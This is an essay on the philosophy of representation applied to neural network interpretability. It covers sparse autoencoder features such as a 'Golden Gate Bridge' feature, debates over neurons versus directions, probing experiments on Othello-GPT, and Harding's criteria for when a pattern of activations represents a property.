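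Shea replies that Krakauer confuses how we can tell that a system has representations with what makes it have them. We need general relativity to explain Mercury's orbit but not a cannonball's path, yet what the theory describes is present in both cases. Similarly, the facts that make content useful in explaining a rat's planning may also be present in a plant, where we can explain everything without mentioning content.

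The analogy is a little awkward for a pluralist. Physicists have good evidence that the same thing is at work in Mercury and the cannonball. Shea can claim that the same thing is at work in the rat and the plant, because both fit his template, but he does not claim this about the rat and a person who believes that Mars rotates.

Shea's later work on concepts gives a reason to expect a difference there. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, a commentary on that work, reports his argument that sentence-like thoughts are not structural representations. On a contour map, the closeness of the lines already represents how steep the ground is, so we cannot also use it to represent something unrelated. Combining a subject with a predicate does much less to limit what we can say, so we can combine "Mars" with "rotates", "is red" or "is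 smaller than Venus". If Shea is right, the relation that explains how a rat's brain represents distance will not explain how the parts of a belief combine to represent that Mars rotates.

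## A language model feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge"

Biologists needed years of recordings to find the frog's fly detectors and the rat's place cells, but researchers studying a language model can find millions of possible vehicles in one project and assign each a content in ordinary words. In the best-known example, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*) labelled one feature of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet "Golden Gate Bridge". When they amplified the feature, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

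A dictionary of labelled features looks rather like one of Tarski's lists, since it pairs vehicles with contents. To tell whether it explains more than Tarski's lists do, we need to know where the features and their labels come from.

### Activations as sums of features

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each of its layers reads the list and adds to it. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream. It then multiplies a fixed direction by that number and adds the result to the stream.

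Single neurons are the obvious place to look for vehicles, but Anthropic (2023) gave a reason to look elsewhere. Many neurons respond to mixtures of inputs that seem unrelated, and in the vision model Inception v1 a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If few concepts matter at any one time, their directions will seldom interfere with each other. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis like this, where **x** is the list of activations:

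*x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ*

Each *f* is the direction for one concept, and there are many more *f*s than *x* has dimensions. Nearly all the *a*s are zero on any given token.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the strength of feature *i* is

*zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)*

where *eᵢ* is a direction, *cᵢ* is a number that sets a threshold, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

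*x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ*

Training adjusts all the directions, the thresholds and the constant *b* to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

*‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + … + zₙ‖dₙ‖)*

The first part measures reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of features, which pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty includes the length of each *dᵢ* because training could otherwise shrink it by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. For a sentence about fog on the bridge, the result might be 6 times a bridge direction plus 2 times a fog direction and a few smaller terms, with millions of other features at zero.

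Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

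Each feature has two directions. *eᵢ* determines when the feature is active, and *dᵢ* is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Training does not require one English description to fit both.

### From texts to a label

To label a feature, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and pick out the passages that activate the feature most. A person or another language model then describes what the passages have in common. The passages for the bridge feature included remarks about seeing the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset, guarding it, and comparing another bridge with it.

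A description can fit the passages it was based on and still fail on others, so researchers score it on new text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways of doing this. In simulation, a model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on each token, and the score depends on how well the predictions correlate with the real activations. In detection, the model only has to pick out the passages that contain a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model has to say whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

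*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that labels score significantly lower on randomly chosen passages than on a mixture of random passages and ones that strongly activate the feature. So a label may describe a feature's strongest activations much better than the rest.

Templeton and colleagues found something similar for the bridge feature when they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label fitted the text at about 1,000 activations. The label fitted very well wherever the feature was strongly active. Weaker activations also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. Perhaps the model uses the feature's strength to represent its confidence that the text concerns the bridge. But Templeton and colleagues also allow that the autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly, or that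 the label may be slightly wrong.

These ratings test whether the text concerns the bridge when the feature is active, but not whether the feature is active whenever the text concerns the bridge, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to measure. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. A simple detector of the English words would have failed both tests.

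As a last check, they fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value while the model answered a question, and the model identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had chosen the label only by looking at what activated the feature, so this was independent evidence that the label had something to do with how the model uses the feature. But the feature never naturally reaches that strength, and nobody would conclude that it normally means *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*.

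### Three facts behind one label

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" could be short for any of these facts:

- Text about the bridge activates the feature.
- Strengthening the feature makes the model write about the bridge.
- The model uses the feature to carry information about the bridge from earlier steps of its computation to later ones.

The ratings and the Wikipedia test support the first, and the intervention supports the second. The third needs evidence about what happens inside the model in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues have such evidence for another feature, which is active on the names of functions that add numbers. If "foo" adds and "bar" calls "foo", the feature is active on "bar" as well. When the model works out the result of code that uses such a function, this feature is among the ten that contribute most to the answer. Forcing it to be active on code that does not add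 makes the model respond as if the code did add.

What activates a feature can differ from what the feature makes the model write. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. From those sentences we might label it "business competition", but strengthening it makes the model more likely to write about war. Labelling it "war" to match this effect would lead us to expect it to be active on accounts of the Battle of the Somme. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combine the two descriptions and conclude that the feature promotes the concept of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

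*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron contributes the name "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects have little in common, and an automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John, so the neuron looks incoherent until we examine what it adds.

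Neander and Millikan disagreed in a similar way about the frog, but the contents they proposed both described the same fly. In a language model, a feature's causes and effects can suggest contents as different as commerce and war. Researchers can learn how the feature works by measuring both directly, but that doesn't establish whether "represents" refers to the causes or the effects.

### How reliable the labels are

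Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels for about 12,000 features, including neurons, from four language models. They compared labels based on the text that activates a feature with labels based on the feature's effects. They produced the effect-based labels in two ways, by calculating which tokens the feature's direction favours and by strengthening the feature to see which tokens became more likely.

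In the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the second five. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labels based on activating text passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% and 74% for the two kinds of label based on effects.

In the output test, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", and did the same with two features chosen at random. A judge then chose which of the three sets of texts matched the label, and would be right a third of the time by guessing. For autoencoder features in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with labels based on activating text, and 56.5% and 54.9% of the time with the other two kinds of label. Labels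 based on both activating text and effects did best overall.

So a label based on activating text is usually accurate about when a feature is active, but is an unreliable guide to what the feature does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by giving each feature two scores, both based on the tokens that the feature's direction favours. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when someone strengthens the feature. Features with high output scores were much better for steering the model towards a concept, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

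In some networks, what activates a feature matches its effect on the output more closely. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited a driving model's camera images by adding stop signs or pedestrians, or by turning a green light red. The features that became more active after an edit also tended to make the model brake when the researchers strengthened them. This may be because a stop sign usually calls for one sensible response, whereas a sentence about business can continue in many ways.

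High scores can also mislead because a feature's label can score well even when the model has learned nothing about language. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels for the randomized copies' features scored about as well as those for the trained models' features. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

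Features from the random networks were mostly active on one token or a few, while those in the later layers of the trained networks were less tied to particular tokens. A feature that is active on the token "bridge" is easy to label, and the label will predict its activity very well, but a random network doesn't use the feature for anything. So a network can have features with high label scores even if it has no knowledge of bridges.

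Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right directions. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as some concepts are in real text, four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

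They then compared ordinary autoencoders on real language models with versions in which they had fixed part of the autoencoder at random. In one version, the directions *dᵢ* kept their random starting values throughout training. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for label quality, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. On a test of whether changing features could edit one fact without disturbing others, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

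Given these results, high scores are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the units in which the model computes, and a vehicle for the model's own contents ought to be such a unit. The bridge label may still be correct, since even a direction chosen partly at random may be active on text about the bridge and influence what the model writes.

### Neurons or directions

If dictionaries are this uncertain, neurons deserve another look, since the model computes their activations itself and no second network has to be trained. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description of a model's computations can be as sparse with neurons as with autoencoder features. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, went much further and argued that researchers had misread the evidence against neurons.

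Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the early examples in Inception v1. At the time, almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer made sense. Cammarata later retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would suggest.

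Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Some apparent exceptions arise because the labelling tool examined only the preceding words. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also seemed to respond to unrelated text, but there it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

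Other neurons make sense once we know their history. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy" and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Without that history, it would be hard to guess what the letters and the phrase have in common. This is the kind of separate explanation that a piecemeal theorist hopes for, since it explains one vehicle and would be useless for the bridge feature. But it also shows how much depends on what we count as one job. Cammarata admits that the 90% would change with that choice and with how many weak activations we include.

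Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, give a different argument for using neurons as the unit of analysis. They look at what a neuron contributes, using the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way of reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) explains that a neuron's contribution is easier to describe than its causes because many different passages can activate the neuron, but it always adds the same direction, multiplied by its activation.

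Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, report the most detailed tests of neuron labels in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents experiment on neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since a model told that a Denver neuron was about Colorado would also do well. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could have repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

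Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, 21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model against 37.9% in the smallest. But the largest had so many neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. Even if each neuron has a simple job, explaining one prediction may require accounting for a great many of them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that the choice of test texts matters, because researchers want to understand models partly in case they behave unexpectedly in new situations.

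Both sides could be right about their own vehicles. Templeton and colleagues compared a sample of features from their smallest dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so the bridge feature is unlikely to be a single neuron. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that the findings can be reconciled because a model has much more need to compress information in the residual stream, which all its layers share, than in its neurons, where superposition would create too much interference. If so, neurons could have simple labels while the residual stream still held more concepts than it has dimensions.

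Still, neurons have one clear advantage as vehicles, which is that the model fixes their number, while researchers choose how many features an autoencoder has. Anthropic trained three dictionaries on the same model. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns against assuming that the directions in such a dictionary are the atoms of the model's representations. If they were, the model could not have both one San Francisco feature and eleven.

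### A mere list or a set of explanations

The entry "Feature 31,164,353: Golden Gate Bridge" explains no more than an entry in the chemist's list of valences. But researchers don't stipulate the label. If the model had learned from different text and that feature had been active on text about the Sydney Opera House, they would have labelled it "Sydney Opera House". So the label, unlike an entry in Tarski's list, depends on how the feature behaves, and there are at least facts behind it that could explain the feature's content.

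Whether they explain it depends on what the label claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish evidence of correlation from evidence about what happens when we intervene. A label's success in predicting the feature's activity on new text is evidence of correlation, and does not establish what the feature causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for more. They note that an explanation compresses data, but that a zip file also does this without helping anyone understand the data. On their view, an explanation is faithful to a model only if its intermediate steps match the model's own. For the bridge feature, this means knowing which earlier steps activate it and how later ones use it. The dictionary's label doesn't include this information, though researchers can investigate it for each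 feature separately.

The label raises another difficulty for a naturalist. The evidence for it is that the feature is active on text *about* the bridge, and "about" is a semantic word. Claude 3 Opus relied on its grasp of what the passages meant when it rated them. The passages can't easily be described as strings of characters instead, because the Russian, Korean and English sentences about the bridge have few characters in common. So the label explains the feature's content by the content of human writing, which itself needs explaining. This doesn't count against the label as research, but it does mean that the base fact for the feature will have to include, or lead back to, the facts about use and history that make "Golden Gate Bridge" the name of that bridge.

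Researchers can apply the same tests to every feature even if the facts they uncover are quite different, so the uniform method of labelling is not good evidence for a single relation R. For example, "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron because of how that neuron developed, while a feature for errors in code is active on misspelled variable names and division by zero but not on misspellings in English prose. If R meant that a feature represents whatever the text that activates it is about, the war feature would have the content *business competition*, regardless of what the feature does. The features of a random network would also have contents, even though the network does not use them.

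The labeller could claim to offer a translation instead of a theory of representation. For Horwich, that would require the feature to have the same use as the phrase "the Golden Gate Bridge". Their uses do overlap, since both occur when people discuss the bridge in various languages or look at a picture of it, and both lead to further talk about it.

But we use the phrase to say particular things about the bridge. We accept "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco" and reject "The Golden Gate Bridge is in Oakland", and Horwich's laws of use concern what people accept. Both sentences are about the bridge, so both should activate the feature, and its activation doesn't show which one the model accepts. On the published evidence, the feature is closer to a heading, such as "concerning the Golden Gate Bridge", than to a name in a sentence. To test whether it works as a name, researchers could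 swap it for a feature for another bridge and see whether the model's answers about location, colour and length changed to match. Even if they did, the feature might be only part of what works as the name. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts.

There may be no existing word for some features. Joshi and colleagues recall Quine's point that behaviour alone allows more than one interpretation of a foreign speaker, and warn that labellers may project human concepts onto structure that does not match them. They suggest that we may sometimes need new words. We have no single word for what the war feature contributes, but we can describe it as war in the sense of "trade war". This description is longer than a label but more accurate, because it covers both what activates the feature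 and what it does.

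## The board squares inside a network that plays Othello

To label the bridge feature, researchers took a direction in a language model's activations and looked for words to describe it. Researchers studying a network that plays Othello instead first chose the contents to look for, the state of each of the board's 64 squares, and then searched the network for their vehicles. One scheme covers all these contents, and a short program can check every attribution, because the moves of a game determine where each disc is.

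Othello's two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. For example, the squares B4, C4 and D4 lie in a line, so a player may move to B4 if it is empty, C4 holds an opponent's disc and D4 holds one of the player's own. If the disc on C4 also belonged to the player, this line would not make B4 a legal move.

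### Finding a board in a list of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. It is built like a small language model, with a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They gave it neither the rules nor any description of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

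After training on the random games, the network's most likely next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It had not simply memorised games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and that copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

To find out whether the network tracks the board, they used probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts some property. Researchers train it on labelled examples, whereas sparse autoencoders, which *From States to Dynamics* (2026) also applies to Othello-GPT, need no labels. In this case the probes had to say whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe gives each answer a score,

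*score = w · x*

where *x* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of fixed weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer of units in between. The table gives the lowest error rate that each kind of probe reached at any layer. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
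| untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself, a worry that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could recover the moves from the activations and work out the board from them. The untrained network partly answers this worry, because its activations also preserve some information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong.

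Li and colleagues got a better answer by changing the activations partway through the computation. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for a chosen square switched from white to black, or from black to white, and then let the network continue. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also receive information from unchanged activations.

If the altered board had seven legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's seven most likely moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. The average across 1,000 test positions was 0.12 errors. It was 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged and scored the predictions against the altered board. The method worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. So the activations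 that the probe reads help determine which moves the network predicts.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white"

Because linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's code for the board was essentially nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear code in the same network by changing the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe that classified squares as mine, yours or empty was right 99.6% of the time, compared with at most 75% for one that classified them as black, white or empty.

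The labels matter because a linear probe can only add up activations with fixed weights. Let *m* be positive when the disc on C4 belongs to the player about to move and negative when it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when *t* × *m* is positive. The probe can read *m*, but it cannot multiply *m* by *t* to tell whether the disc is black.

Linear directions also made the interventions simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This produced 0.10 errors on average, about as few as the earlier method. They also removed a disc from the encoded board by adding the "empty" direction, with 0.02 errors.

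If the vehicle is a direction in the activations, then *black* is the wrong content for it, because the same direction corresponds to black discs on black's turn and white discs on white's. We can still assign the content *black*, but only to a different vehicle that combines that direction with whatever activations indicate whose turn it is. So we can't choose the contents before the vehicles.

With this freedom, a researcher could try one set of labels after another until a linear probe succeeded, a risk much like the one Ryder saw in setting thresholds case by case. But there are independent reasons to prefer "mine" and "yours". The rules treat the two colours alike, so the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one move to another, draw only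 on every second move, and so only on one player's moves. By Shea's test of direct explanation, *black* does worse than *mine*, because a disc's colour explains a legal move only if we add whose turn it is.

Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. They imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. But if the network uses the neuron to calculate gravity, which depends on the square of the distance, we have a reason for the second description that doesn't depend on our habits. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) is more permissive, and allows principles that connect activations with the board in either black-and-white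 or mine-and-yours form. That is harmless if we only want to decode the board, but a given direction represents something different under each form.

The vehicles, like the contents, may form a system. Separate probes treat the directions for "C4 is mine", "C4 is yours" and "D4 is mine" as unrelated. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts. If the direction for "C4 is mine" has one part for C4 and another for *mine*, a theorist could explain its content from those parts, as Horwich explains "Mars rotates", and would need far fewer base facts.

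Even so, the network works out these contents in different ways. A square stops being empty as soon as its name appears in the list of moves, and Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first set of attention heads. Working out ownership takes several more layers, because discs change colour during the game.

### Later replications and doubts

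In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report up to 99% accuracy in relating the models' features to the board without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the view, supported by most later work, that the network first updates its record of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

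Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks how much of a probe's score we could get without the network. To set a floor, Garg trained classifiers on simple facts about who placed each disc, without working out any changes of colour. They were right about 80% of the squares. The ceiling is 100%, since the moves determine the board. Garg then measures how much of the gap a probe closes:

*(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

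For the linear probe of black, white and empty this is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30, so its 74% accuracy gives no evidence that the network keeps track of changes of colour. The linear probe for mine and yours scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, closing 92% of the gap, which strongly supports the second scheme. But Garg's method tests only what information the activations contain, not whether the network uses it.

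Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. This became more common towards the end, perhaps because a simpler rule may often be enough when few squares are empty. Yet changing the encoded board still changed the predictions late in the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the change. The network probably has more than one way to find legal moves, and only some of them use the encoded board.

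Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raise the most serious doubt in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They assigned a random 0 or 1 to each board, took networks that already predicted Othello moves, trained them further on a few of these examples, and looked at their answers for other lists of moves. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for two lists that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the same type of network as Othello-GPT) scored 0.70, and one with no previous training in Othello scored 0.71.

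Vafa and colleagues suspect that such networks group together boards that have the same legal moves. When they trained a network to output the whole board, its boards often contained mistakes but still had the right legal moves, so they describe it as having recovered "enough of" the board.

These experiments show what networks do when trained on a new task, so they don't refute the evidence that Othello-GPT uses the board to predict moves. But they do suggest a rival content, *a board on which these moves are legal*, and the earlier interventions exclude it less well than they seem to. Li and Nanda judged each change by its effect on legal moves. If a disc makes no difference to any legal move, changing it would count as a success even if the network ignored the change. The probes find such discs in the activations too, but that doesn't show that the network uses them.

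### Harding's three tests for one square

In 2023, Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three conditions that many philosophers place on representation and turned them into tests for neural networks. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

- the pattern carries information about the property;
- the system uses that information to perform its task;
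- the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Let the property *Z* be whether C4 is mine, yours or empty, and let *h* be the activations at some layer. The information that *h* carries about *Z* is the amount by which learning *h* reduces our uncertainty about *Z*:

*I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)*

H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* before we learn *h*, and H(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss on new examples can't be lower than H(*Z* | *h*), so a low loss shows that *h* carries a good deal of information about *Z*. The probes for "mine" and "yours" easily meet this test, which doesn't require them to be infallible. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that information in Dretske's strict sense would rule out misrepresentation, but that weaker notions of information allow it.

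To test for use, Harding would reduce the information about C4, leave all other information unchanged, and see whether the network's predictions get worse in the expected way. In the position where the player may move to B4 because the opponent's disc on C4 lies between B4 and D4, the network should become less certain that B4 is legal. Its predictions about moves unrelated to C4 should stay the same, and in a position where C4 affects no legal move, no predictions should change. The condition therefore doesn't require C4 to matter on every turn.

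Li, Nanda and their colleagues replaced the information instead of reducing it, which Harding treats as a related kind of intervention. Their results are good evidence that the network uses the information. The results are also some evidence that the interventions left the information about other squares intact, because disturbing it would often have produced wrong moves elsewhere on the board.

We can test for misrepresentation by starting from a mistake the network makes. Suppose it wrongly predicts that B4 is an illegal move, and the probe classifies C4 as the player's own when it is the opponent's. If we correct the activations for C4 and the network then predicts that B4 is legal, the original activations misrepresented C4. The end of the game would be a good place to look for such cases, since the probes are less accurate there. The interventions already show that this sort of error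 is possible, because changing the activations for C4 makes the network predict moves that are wrong for the real game.

Two papers do without the third condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own account of belief, which requires accuracy and use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also objects to tying representation to a particular task, because we could then say much less about what a network represents in general. In Othello, the third condition nearly follows from the second. If the network uses the direction for C4, pushing that direction the wrong way will sometimes produce a wrong move. The reference to a task is harder to drop, because a move is wrong only by some standard, and here the standard comes from the task of predicting legal moves.

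### An erasure method that removes too much

Reducing information about C4 while leaving everything else alone is difficult, and Harding argues that a popular method doesn't ensure it. Iterative null space projection works like this:

1. Train a linear probe to read the property.
2. Remove from the activations the component that the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds.

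If the network then does worse, researchers are inclined to conclude that it was using the property. But the directions for two properties can overlap. Let *w* be the direction for C4, with length 1, and let *v* be the direction for D4. Removing the component along *w* changes the activations from *h* to *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*, and the score for D4 changes from *v* · *h* to

*v · h − (w · h)(v · w)*

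The score for D4 stays the same only if *v* and *w* are perpendicular or there was nothing along *w* to remove. Otherwise the method also changes what the activations indicate about D4, and a bad prediction about B4 could be due to the change to either square. In Harding's terms, the method does not control for other properties. Some directions must overlap when there are more properties than dimensions, as superposition implies there are in language models.

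Harding also objects that a nonlinear probe may still be able to read the property after the procedure, and that the method removes all the linear information it can, although a smaller reduction would be enough for the test and would disturb other properties less. Harding still thinks the method can give a rough indication of whether the network uses the information. Harding suggests a better alternative, which is to adjust the activations step by step with a penalty for any change in the outputs of probes for other properties. For C4, these properties would include the other 63 squares and the discs that have just changed colour, which Nanda and colleagues found the network also encodes.

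Adding a vector for C4 can disturb D4 in the same way if the directions overlap. The difference is that Nanda and colleagues predicted which moves should become legal and which should not, and such a specific change is much harder to produce by accident than a general fall in performance.

### Whether the tests need a theory of content

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, want more work like Harding's. They think theories of content can help researchers design better experiments. For instance, interpretability researchers use "feature" for both vehicles and contents, and the philosophers' distinction would keep the two apart. Theories based on structural correspondence give researchers a reason to compare the relations among activations with relations in the world, which a probe for one property does not do. Williams and colleagues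 also doubt that there must be one correct way to divide a network into parts. A researcher can take what is useful from several theories without first deciding which is true.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, don't object to engineers calling any useful internal encoding a representation, but they argue that anyone who moves from this usage to the philosopher's must explain "what the representational relation consists in" and what fixes content. Their target is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that large models with different designs and training data come to represent the world in similar ways because they all approximate the same underlying reality. The evidence is that these models increasingly encode the same inputs as similar. Landau and Keren reply that this similarity doesn't settle what the models represent, because the disjunction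 problem arises for correlations of this kind too.

These claims do need an explanation, but how general it must be depends on the claim. The Platonic hypothesis is about models of every kind, so its defenders need an account of content that covers them all. Someone who says that a direction in Othello-GPT represents the square C4 needs to explain only what makes that direction represent it. Anyone who speaks of "the representational relation" assumes that both explanations would describe the same relation.

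Harding's criteria might seem to supply the general relation after all. Harding denies that they are a theory, or necessary and sufficient conditions, and calls them "building blocks". But a footnote allows that researchers could in practice treat them as "crudely necessary and sufficient". That would give us:

*h represents Z if and only if h carries information about Z, the system uses that information for its task, and h could misrepresent Z.*

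*Z* is a separate term in this formula, as *y* is in *xRy*. "Misrepresent" is a semantic word, but Harding's test replaces it with a claim about what would happen if someone changed the activations to match the actual state of *Z*. With that replacement, the formula looks very much like a strongly relational account, at least for trained networks.

As a theory, however, it doesn't settle what the network represents. On any single turn, changing C4 from mine to yours is the same as changing its colour, so *black* and *mine* can both pass all three tests. We can exclude *black* by requiring that the network read its own activations linearly. Harding proposes such a requirement, but treats it as defeasible and dependent on the network. Harding also says that the criteria do little to make content determinate, and accepts that if no intervention can separate two properties, there may be no fact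 about which one a pattern represents.

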